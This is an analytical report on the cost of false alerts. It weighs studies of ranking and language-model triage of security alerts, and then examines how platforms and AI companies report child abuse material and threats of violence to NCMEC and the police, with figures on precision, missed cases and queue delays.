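Ranking leaves every alert available but lets analysts start with the likeliest attacks and stop when they run out of time. One popular method is risk-based alerting, which scores each alert partly by what else has happened on the same computer or account. Companies have reported large savings from it, including an 80% cut in alerts, but Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as its first systematic evaluation. They tested five hypotheses about what distinguishes true alerts from false ones:

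| Hypothesis | Alerts that score higher | Average ranking score alone | Average weight in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Those from rules that their authors rated more serious | 0.72 | 12% |
| Accumulation | Those with many other alerts on the same machine within about a minute | 0.81 | 24% |
| Variety | Those with many different kinds of alert on the same machine within about an hour | 0.87 | 44% |
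| Rarity | Those of a kind that seldom occurs | 0.48 | 10% |
| Irregularity | Those that don't recur on a regular schedule | 0.57 | 10% |

The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The weighted combination averaged 0.92 across eight data sets, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. For each data set, Uetz and colleagues took the weights from the other seven, so the method was not fitted to the alerts it ranked. Scores for severity alone ranged widely, from 0.50 to 1.00, and beat the combination on two data sets.

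The saving is clearest in the two data sets with the smallest share of true alerts. The first had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, while the top tenth by severity would contain about 29. The second had 51 true alerts and 1,768 false ones. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 50 of the true alerts, while the top tenth by severity would contain about eight. An analyst who checked only the top tenth of the combined ranking would have missed one true alert in each data set, but in the first would still have checked about 20 false alerts for every true one.

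A ranking that misses one alert in 44 may miss a larger or smaller share of incidents. The eight data sets come from only five staged attacks, each with several steps and many alerts. An attack that sets off a single alert would score low on accumulation and variety, which together account for 68% of the weight. If the ranking missed such an attack, the average over all true alerts would hardly change. Only one data set contains everyday activity from a real company, and the attack in it was simulated.

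Uetz and colleagues also assume that every alert takes equally long to check, which they admit may be too simple. If true alerts took ten times as long as false ones, roughly as new incidents did in Khalili's records, checking the top tenth of the data set with 44 would take about 14% of the total checking time. False alerts near the top may also be slow to check, because high-ranked alerts usually have other alerts nearby to look at.

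The best version of the ranking takes about 30 minutes to score an alert because it counts other alerts that arrive both before and after that one. If the software uses only earlier alerts, it can rank immediately, but the ranking's average score falls to 0.75. The delay may be acceptable with a one-hour deadline. If 11 alerts arrive each hour, and an analyst who can check 12 an hour receives only the top tenth, the analyst would finish almost every check in the remaining 30 minutes. With a 30-minute deadline, the better ranking would always come too late.

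More complex software doesn't necessarily rank alerts better. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for security data, reports a test in which the model ranked 47,064 groups of alerts from six simulated networks. When only the top 25% of groups were kept, the model's ranking retained 6% of those linked to attacks. Ranking the groups by number of alerts retained 42%, and choosing at random would have retained about 25%. The model had little more than the rule names and rough counts to work with, so this is evidence against using a language model to rank on so little information, not against language models in general.

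### Letting a language model close alerts

In Canale's simulation, a language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and devices involved. If it judged the alert harmless with at least 70% confidence, it closed the alert. There were 73 attacks in the period he scored, and the detectors had found 39 of them before the model saw anything:

| | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
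|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |

An attack counts as lost only if no alert about it reached an analyst. Flash-lite was shown part of an attack in 59 alerts and closed 31 of them, but some of those attacks were not lost because it left another alert about them open. Neither model cited an event that wasn't there, so invented evidence did not cause the errors.

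*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* gives some idea of why models close real alerts. It tested five ways of organising a model that could search a network's logs for evidence. Of 1,247 sampled alerts, 225 were related to an attack, and every approach missed at least 40.4% of those. The models often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing. Asking a model to review its own work made things worse. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

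The researchers then built a system in which one model proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

That is a large improvement, but the test was easy in one respect. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing everything else would have missed only five attack alerts, two fewer than the new system missed, although nobody would know to do this in advance. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website, and only two came from the more serious step of gaining higher privileges. The 3.1% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the system would miss the later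 stages of an attack.

Careful checking by software also takes time. *CORTEX* divides the work of checking each alert among several models and takes a median of 152 seconds, compared with 45 for a single model. Software can check many alerts at once, so this delay need not grow with the queue, but analysts have about two and a half minutes less before each deadline. The "false positive rate" in *CORTEX* fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. This rate is based on alerts that the software marked as needing no action, so, read literally, it measures missed incidents, not false alerts.

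### Limiting what the model may close

The limits in the last row of Canale's table are fixed rules that the model cannot change. They allowed it to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detectors had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. These rules recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false positives a day. However, a model's stated confidence is a weak safeguard. Some small models that Canale trained for the task reported 90% confidence in every answer.

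Canale then tested a complete system with better detectors, in which alerts with a high risk score or a rare, severe signal went straight to analysts. In three simulated periods of two days each, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The system removed about two thirds of the false positives rather than 90%, but lost far fewer attacks. With only 25 cases, the true share of such attacks lost could be as high as 12% by the rule of three. On three new periods, which he generated after settling the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

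Much of the improvement came from the detectors rather than the limits on closing alerts. In one period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it worked behind simpler detectors and 67% behind better ones, with the same number of false positives. Over the three periods, it closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every attack it could have lost still had at least one other alert. This was because the better detectors used graph fusion, which spreads an attack over several people and devices. Without the limits, Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks and saved analysts 2.5 false positives a day. Because of the redundant alerts, analysts had 4.3 separate files to open for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 for a simpler method.

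Training can push a model the other way. Canale trained a small model with rewards that made closing an alert worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. By the expected-cost formula, this treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false positive. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this training, and between 43% and 86% after it, across six training runs. Canale suspects the rewards caused the increase but couldn't confirm it, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

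### A trial with 167 analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's phishing triage agent with professional analysts. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious, closes those it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest for analysts. Each analyst in the trial judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono gave each analyst one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

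One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the front. A third had the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. All three groups checked every email, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if analysts had never seen the emails that the agent cleared:

| | Without the agent | With an agent that makes no errors | With an agent of 80% precision and sensitivity |
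|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute | 1 | 6.5 times as many | 5 times as many |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 70% |

Most of the gain in speed came from skipping the cleared emails. The last column is more realistic, because Bono says 80% is close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples. In that column, the agent wrongly closes a fifth of malicious emails and analysts dismiss some of the rest. The fall in sensitivity from 79% to 70% was not statistically significant, and Bono concluded that the gains implied "no protection costs". That conclusion is too strong, because although the nine-point fall, or four points after adjusting for analysts' experience, could be due to chance, the trial doesn't rule out a real loss.

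Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had cleared, while those without the agent missed 17%. Bono takes this as a reason not to have analysts review cleared emails, but it is an equally good reason to have them review those emails without seeing the verdict.

Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves analysts at one American hospital network more than 200 hours a month, but this saving is hard to judge without knowing how many malicious emails the agent closed. Microsoft also cites "independent" randomised studies in which accuracy improved by 77%, the same figure as in Bono's trial.

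No field study published in 2026 seems to have measured both the time saved and the incidents missed. The earlier comparison by Bono and colleagues of organisations using Microsoft's assistant measured how quickly they resolved cases but did not count missed incidents, and the time saving appeared only in the third month. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, an even earlier paper by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, tested tasks such as summarising an incident and analysing a script, but not deciding which alerts to close.

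DeepCASE, an older system that Ndichu and colleagues list, lets analysts label similar events as a group. On real company data, it cut their workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. But if one alert in 7,100 is true, as at the supercomputing centre, 0.001% of all alerts could amount to 7% of the true ones.

### When a filter is worth its misses

Suppose the lone analyst with 12 checks an hour and a one-hour deadline gets a filter that closes 90% of false alerts and a third of real ones, much like Gemini 4 without limits. The analyst then has so few alerts left that nearly all of them get a verdict in time. About 67% of detected incidents are therefore answered in time, and the filter has closed the rest. The table uses the simplest queueing model and treats each real alert as a separate incident:

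| Incidents answered within an hour | 8 alerts an hour | 11 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 98% | 63% |
| Filter closes alerts | 67% | 67% |
| Filter moves the same alerts to the back of the queue | 99% | 87% |

At 11 alerts an hour the filter helps slightly, but at eight it does serious harm. The two effects balance at about 10.9 alerts an hour, when the analyst is busy 91% of the time. A more accurate filter is worth using at lower loads:

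| Share of real alerts that the filter closes | Load above which the filter helps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1 alerts an hour |
| 10% | 9.7 alerts an hour |
| 33% | 10.9 alerts an hour |
| 44% | 11.2 alerts an hour |

Whether the filter helps also depends on the deadline. If the analyst had four hours instead of one, 98% of incidents would be answered in time at 11 alerts an hour without the filter, but still only 67% with it. If the deadline were 15 minutes, the filter would raise the share from 22% to 62%.

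At both loads, moving doubtful alerts to the back of the queue does better than closing them, because the analyst still reaches many of the real ones in time. But moving them saves no checking time, while closing them saves about 49 minutes of every hour at the higher load. A team that can keep up with its alerts should therefore use the model to rank them. Closing alerts makes more sense for a team that would otherwise leave most of them unopened.

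### Auditing closed alerts

A team that lets software close alerts should store each closed alert with the reason for closing it, then recheck a random sample. The simplest way to keep the recheck blind is to remove the software's verdict and mix the sample into the ordinary queue, if the extra work doesn't delay new alerts.

Random checks take a lot of time when incidents are rare. At 11 alerts an hour, with one in 100 real, the filter in the example closes about 7,080 alerts in 30 days and saves 590 hours. About 26 of the closed alerts are real. To find ten of them, reviewers would need to check about 2,680 randomly chosen closed alerts, which would take 223 hours.

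A team can estimate the miss rate with less work by running test incidents, which are harmless imitations of attacks. If the filter closes 33 out of 100, the true miss rate for those kinds of attack is probably between 24% and 42%. Ndichu and colleagues describe a limit of 2% as typical for filters in use. To show that a filter meets that limit, a team would need to run about 150 test incidents and lose none. The team should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and include types of attack that were not used to tune it.

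Each exclusion needs an owner, a written reason and an expiry date. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend an expiry date so that someone has to decide whether to keep the exclusion. Reviewing every exclusion once a year would be manageable even for a collection as large as Sigma, where they found 1,381 still in force, or about 27 to review each week. Broad exclusions and those on rules that have no substitute should be reviewed first.

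Letting an exclusion lapse on its expiry date could flood the queue with returning alerts, so its owner should first run the rule without it on a week of stored records. If few alerts come back, the owner can delete the exclusion. If many do, someone should check a sample of them before renewing the exclusion with a new date.

The monthly report should then put the misses beside the time saved. An incident counts as missed if no other alert about it reached an analyst in time. For the filter in the example, the report might look like this:

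| Monthly figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking time saved | 590 hours |
| Time spent rechecking closed alerts | 223 hours |
| Net time saved | 367 hours |
| Incidents found among the 2,680 rechecked alerts | 10 |
| Estimated incidents among all closed alerts (95% interval) | 26 (13 to 49) |
| Detected incidents answered within an hour | 67%, compared with 63% before the filter |

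## Measuring the cost in reports of online abuse and AI misuse

A SOC that filters its own alerts saves time but also bears the harm from any attacks it misses. Online platforms and AI companies often pass what their detectors flag to a clearinghouse or a police force. A false report then has very little effect on the sender, but the recipient spends time checking it and may get to a real case later as a result.

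### From a platform's detector to the police

US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Platforms look for CSAM in two main ways, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and classifiers estimate whether a new image is abusive. NCMEC labels files, looks for signs that a child is in immediate danger, and makes each report available to the police.

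NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. About two million, or nearly 5,500 a day, concerned the United States. NCMEC escalated 53,000 of the 21.3 million, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. A child whose report looks routine may therefore wait behind many others.

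Only 48% of the reported images and 28% of the videos were unique. Some repeats are still useful, since an old image can be evidence against someone who has just shared it. NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that the counts measure neither how many children suffer abuse nor how many cases the police open.

The main study of how this system works is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), from the Stanford Internet Observatory. In an article for Lawfare, the researchers wrote that officers felt unable to prioritise reports well. Officers believed they spent time on reports that didn't deserve it and overlooked others that looked minor but mattered. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* attributes this to low-quality reports from platforms, NCMEC's slow progress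 on technology to help police triage reports, and legal limits on what NCMEC and the police may do. A shorter queue helps, but real cases still wait as long as the rest if officers can't tell which reports are urgent.

Investigators have since complained about Meta, which sent nearly 11 million of the 2025 reports. One told the Guardian that many of Meta's tips were "just kind of junk", according to Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. Some described nothing criminal, and others suggested a crime but lacked the images or text needed to pursue it. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials called many of the tips "trash", as Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*. In a letter to the Senate, Meta (2026) objected to NCMEC's similar description of its reports. The complaints are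 good evidence that poor reports frustrate investigators, but they don't show how many hours investigators spend on them or how long other cases wait.

### What share of reports the police can use

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police, usually including user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company supplied too little information or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. The total is about two million more than the number of reports it received, so the categories overlap, and neither count can be used to calculate the exact share of reports that are usable.

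Earlier figures, from NCMEC's *Briefly*, are easier to interpret. The last column follows from the other two:

| Year | Informational reports | Share of all reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 million | 37% | 19 million |
| 2022 | 15 million | 51% | 14 million |
| 2023 | 18 million | 50% | 18 million |
| 2024 | 4.6 million | 22% | 16 million |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of reports that were not informational rose from 50% to 78%, but the number of these reports fell by about two million, so the police received fewer leads. NCMEC says that better reporting was only part of the reason for the change.

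These labels describe what a report contains, and the police may still find a referral useless. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's findings on eight companies, including Snapchat. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and considered more than 80% of those unusable. Officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports, so this share can't safely be applied to all 752,000 reports the company sent.

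More than 90% of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, were unusable at first because they contained too little information about the user. Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included any location, down from 35% a year earlier. NCMEC and the Senate call such reports "inactionable", but they differ from hospital alarms that need no action. A report with no location may describe a child in real danger whom nobody can find, and counting it as a false alert would hide the sender's failure to provide enough information.

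### A million false reports from one company

The clearest example of false reports comes from Amazon, which scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. It removed anything that might be CSAM and reported it automatically. Amazon told the Senate in a letter that it sent 1,098,047 such reports in 2025. Its staff later reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest, so the precision was 0.4%, or about one in 251 reports.

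Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon told Bloomberg it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". This was sensible for cleaning training data, since discarding a harmless picture does very little harm, but much less suitable for deciding what to report. Amazon used the same threshold for both, which left NCMEC to deal with the resulting false alerts.

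Reviewing each report for one minute would have taken about 18,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. NCMEC probably spent far less time, because the reports contained too little information to investigate. They didn't include the file or its hash, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Nobody outside Amazon could therefore discover the error. Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, wrote for Stanford CIS that all the reports had flagged known CSAM, but Amazon's own review later contradicted this.

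Amazon's reports also distorted national statistics. In NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, AI-related reports rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold increase. A later version of the page, *Generative AI*, leaves out Amazon's reports and puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. But the overall total of 21.3 million reports still seems to include Amazon's, because the Senate's figures for the eight companies add up to 81% of that total only if Amazon's million reports are counted.

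A company-wide average would also have obscured the fault. Amazon says that it and its subsidiaries filed 1,120,171 reports in 2025, of which 26,500 were confirmed. The 22,124 reports that did not come from web scanning were apparently all confirmed. Companies should therefore publish precision separately for each detector.

Amazon now has people check detections from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon therefore pays to check its own false alerts, which gives it a reason to improve the detector.

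### Why companies over-report

Suppose a false report costs a platform 10 cents to send and costs the receivers $20 to check, and the platform expects to lose $1,000 for each real case it fails to report. By the expected-cost formula, the platform should report anything with at least a one in 10,000 chance of being real. If it also had to pay for the receivers' time, the threshold would be about one in 50.

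But a missed case may harm a child far more than it harms the platform. If we value that harm at $1 million, the threshold falls to one in 50,000, and the platform should report even more than it would choose to. So we can't conclude from the receivers' costs alone that companies report too much. But the formula assumes that somebody checks every report, and police who can't keep up may never reach the real cases.

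Legal duties and political pressure encourage companies to send more reports. Meta's head of child safety policy told the New Mexico court that the company over-reported because of federal reporting law. In April 2025, US Senator Blackburn wrote to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about what her office called an "alarming decrease" in their reports (*Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online*, 2025). A year later, Discord was one of the eight companies in the Senate inquiry into poor reports, partly because it routinely reported adult and gory images that had nothing to do with child exploitation.

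Pressure on companies can also improve the quality of their reports. In August 2026, NCMEC told the Senate that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. X.AI had resubmitted its past reports with fuller information, and TikTok had greatly reduced the amount of irrelevant material it sent. The Senate's summary does not measure whether the police now reach children sooner.

Some improvements could add delay. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Discord planned to combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates. If reports arise evenly through the day, each waits six hours on average before it leaves the company, unless Discord sends urgent ones at once. The wait would be worthwhile if having fewer duplicates saved real cases more than six hours in later queues, but Discord can't tell from its own records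 whether it does.

A better detector avoids this trade-off. OpenAI estimates that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, and precision would rise from 20% to about 38%.

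A platform that judged the classifier only by those savings in workload would not notice that it misses some groups of children more often than others. In a separate evaluation, its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. It was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an image in the Black-tagged group. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers publish no comparable figures.

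### How OpenAI handles a flagged account

AI companies also have to decide what to do about users who may be planning violence. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes four stages:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained staff read it in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. Investigators assess the escalated cases in more depth, using structured criteria.
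4. The company notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out that the company gave no baseline. Without the number of accounts that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned, we can't tell from the figure how busy the reviewers were or how many cases they dismissed. According to the Chinese news site Sina (2026), OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026 and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

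OpenAI reports child abuse far more often than it makes referrals for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The law requires the CyberTipline reports, while OpenAI sets its own criteria for violence referrals, so the two rates don't show that the company is stricter about one kind of harm. OpenAI may also send several reports about the same user or file, according to an earlier child safety report, so the total isn't a count of offenders.

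### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged chats about gun violence by Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Staff debated whether to contact the police, according to a TechCrunch article in the AI Incident Database, *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, the company told the Associated Press (*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

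According to the published accounts, the reviewers had read the chats when they made their decision. None of the accounts attributes that decision to the number of alerts, so the case is not evidence that false alerts delayed a response. A shorter queue would not have helped unless the reviewers had also decided differently.

As in the Capita case, the response time depends on the end point chosen. The ban came less than a month after the alert, but the first contact with the police came at least 225 days after it.

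The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had changed its thresholds and would now refer an account like the first one. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who evade bans. Its criteria now allow for a user who never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack.

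British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, and victims and their families have also sued. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders decided only to suspend the account. The Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) reports in the column *AI & Law* that OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. If the allegation is true, the reviewers judged the case correctly and the failure came after their review.

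Jeong notes that nobody has yet proved how specific the chats were, who made the decision or whether a report would have prevented the attack. A report to the police would have started a second wait, of unknown length, for an officer to open it, assess it and act.

### Reporting more or reporting less

The best argument for reporting more is that the police may have information the company lacks, so a company that waits until its own evidence is conclusive may report too late. The police may know about earlier calls to the same address, or hold a report from another company that looks weak by itself. The Stanford researchers' interviews support this argument, because officers said some reports that had looked minor proved important.

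But most people who write about violence are not planning any. OpenAI itself lists fiction, history, politics and anger among the reasons. Suppose its systems flag 50,000 accounts, of which five belong to people who will carry out an attack. The table compares two invented standards for referral. Under the strict one, reviewers wrongly refer 0.1% of the other users, and under the looser one, 1%:

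| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Other people referred | 50 | 500 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Police time, at five hours per referral | 260 hours | 2,520 hours |

Under the looser standard, the police receive referrals for two more attackers and 450 more people who would have harmed nobody. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether those 450 people face a brief check that leaves no lasting record or armed officers at the door. It also depends on whether the police can spare another 2,260 hours and still reach the four attackers in time.

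People who are wrongly reported may have no way to object. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but a user who doesn't know about a police referral can't challenge it. Others may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including some it might have directed to help. Companies don't have to count these harms, so they can easily leave them out when they set a reporting threshold.

A company can face legal risk whether or not it hands over a conversation. Jeong explains that under Korean law, it may have to show an urgent threat to life or safety if it does, and may face a negligence claim if it does not. He adds that a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. This could discourage companies from looking at all, which would shorten the queue only because incidents would go undetected.

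When a company investigates more deeply before referring a case to the police, as OpenAI describes, it takes on some of the checking the police would otherwise do and spares some innocent people a police visit. But the investigation takes time, and the company still can't see police records. A quick referral marked as uncertain is probably better when a threat may be hours away, while the company should do more of the checking itself when a chat is ambiguous and shows no sign of urgency.

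### The figures each organisation would have to share

No single measurement covers the whole response in either reporting chain, so each organisation could meet its own target while the full response took weeks. The only response time in NCMEC's 2025 report is the average of 2.6 days that companies took to remove images or videos after NCMEC notified them, which does not measure how long a child waited for help.

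Adding up the organisations' averages would not solve the problem. Means can be added only if they cover the same reports, and the police average may leave out every report that nobody opened. Medians don't generally add up even for the same reports. The organisations would need to give each case an identifier that stays with it, and share at least the following:

| Organisation | Times for each case | Counts | Results |
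|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or AI company | Upload or message, automated flag, first opened by a person, report sent | Accounts flagged, reviewed, dismissed, banned and reported, for each detector | Reports retracted, successful appeals, sensitivity and false positive rate |
| Clearinghouse | Arrival, first opened, made available to a police force | Duplicates, urgent reports, and reports without a location, for each sender | Reports returned for correction |
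| Police | Arrival, first opened, verdict, first step to protect someone | Reports never opened, and hours spent on each sender's reports | Whether each report was true and needed action, and whether anyone suffered harm from a false one |

The middle row does not apply to violence referrals that go straight from an AI company to the police. The police should also record serious cases they learned of some other way, so that the companies can check whether their detectors missed them.

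Getting the results back to the sender is probably the hardest part. Snap, which owns Snapchat, told the Senate that it changed its reporting in May 2024 after police feedback, and xAI (2026) described a "continuous, collaborative feedback loop" with NCMEC. But NCMEC met X.AI's staff without success, and X.AI's reports improved only after NCMEC took the matter to X Corp., the company behind the social network X. Even basic counts can be hard to obtain. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) had to ask NCMEC how many of the companies' AI-related reports it had made available to US police. About half the companies examined in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) either disclosed nothing or released data with severe quality problems.

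Linking the records would create a privacy risk, since they would identify victims and people wrongly suspected. To reduce that risk, an independent body could hold the times and outcomes without the conversations or images, and publish only totals. It could then simulate the police queue with and without the false reports, as a SOC can with its own alerts, and estimate how many hours each sender's false reports delay a real case.
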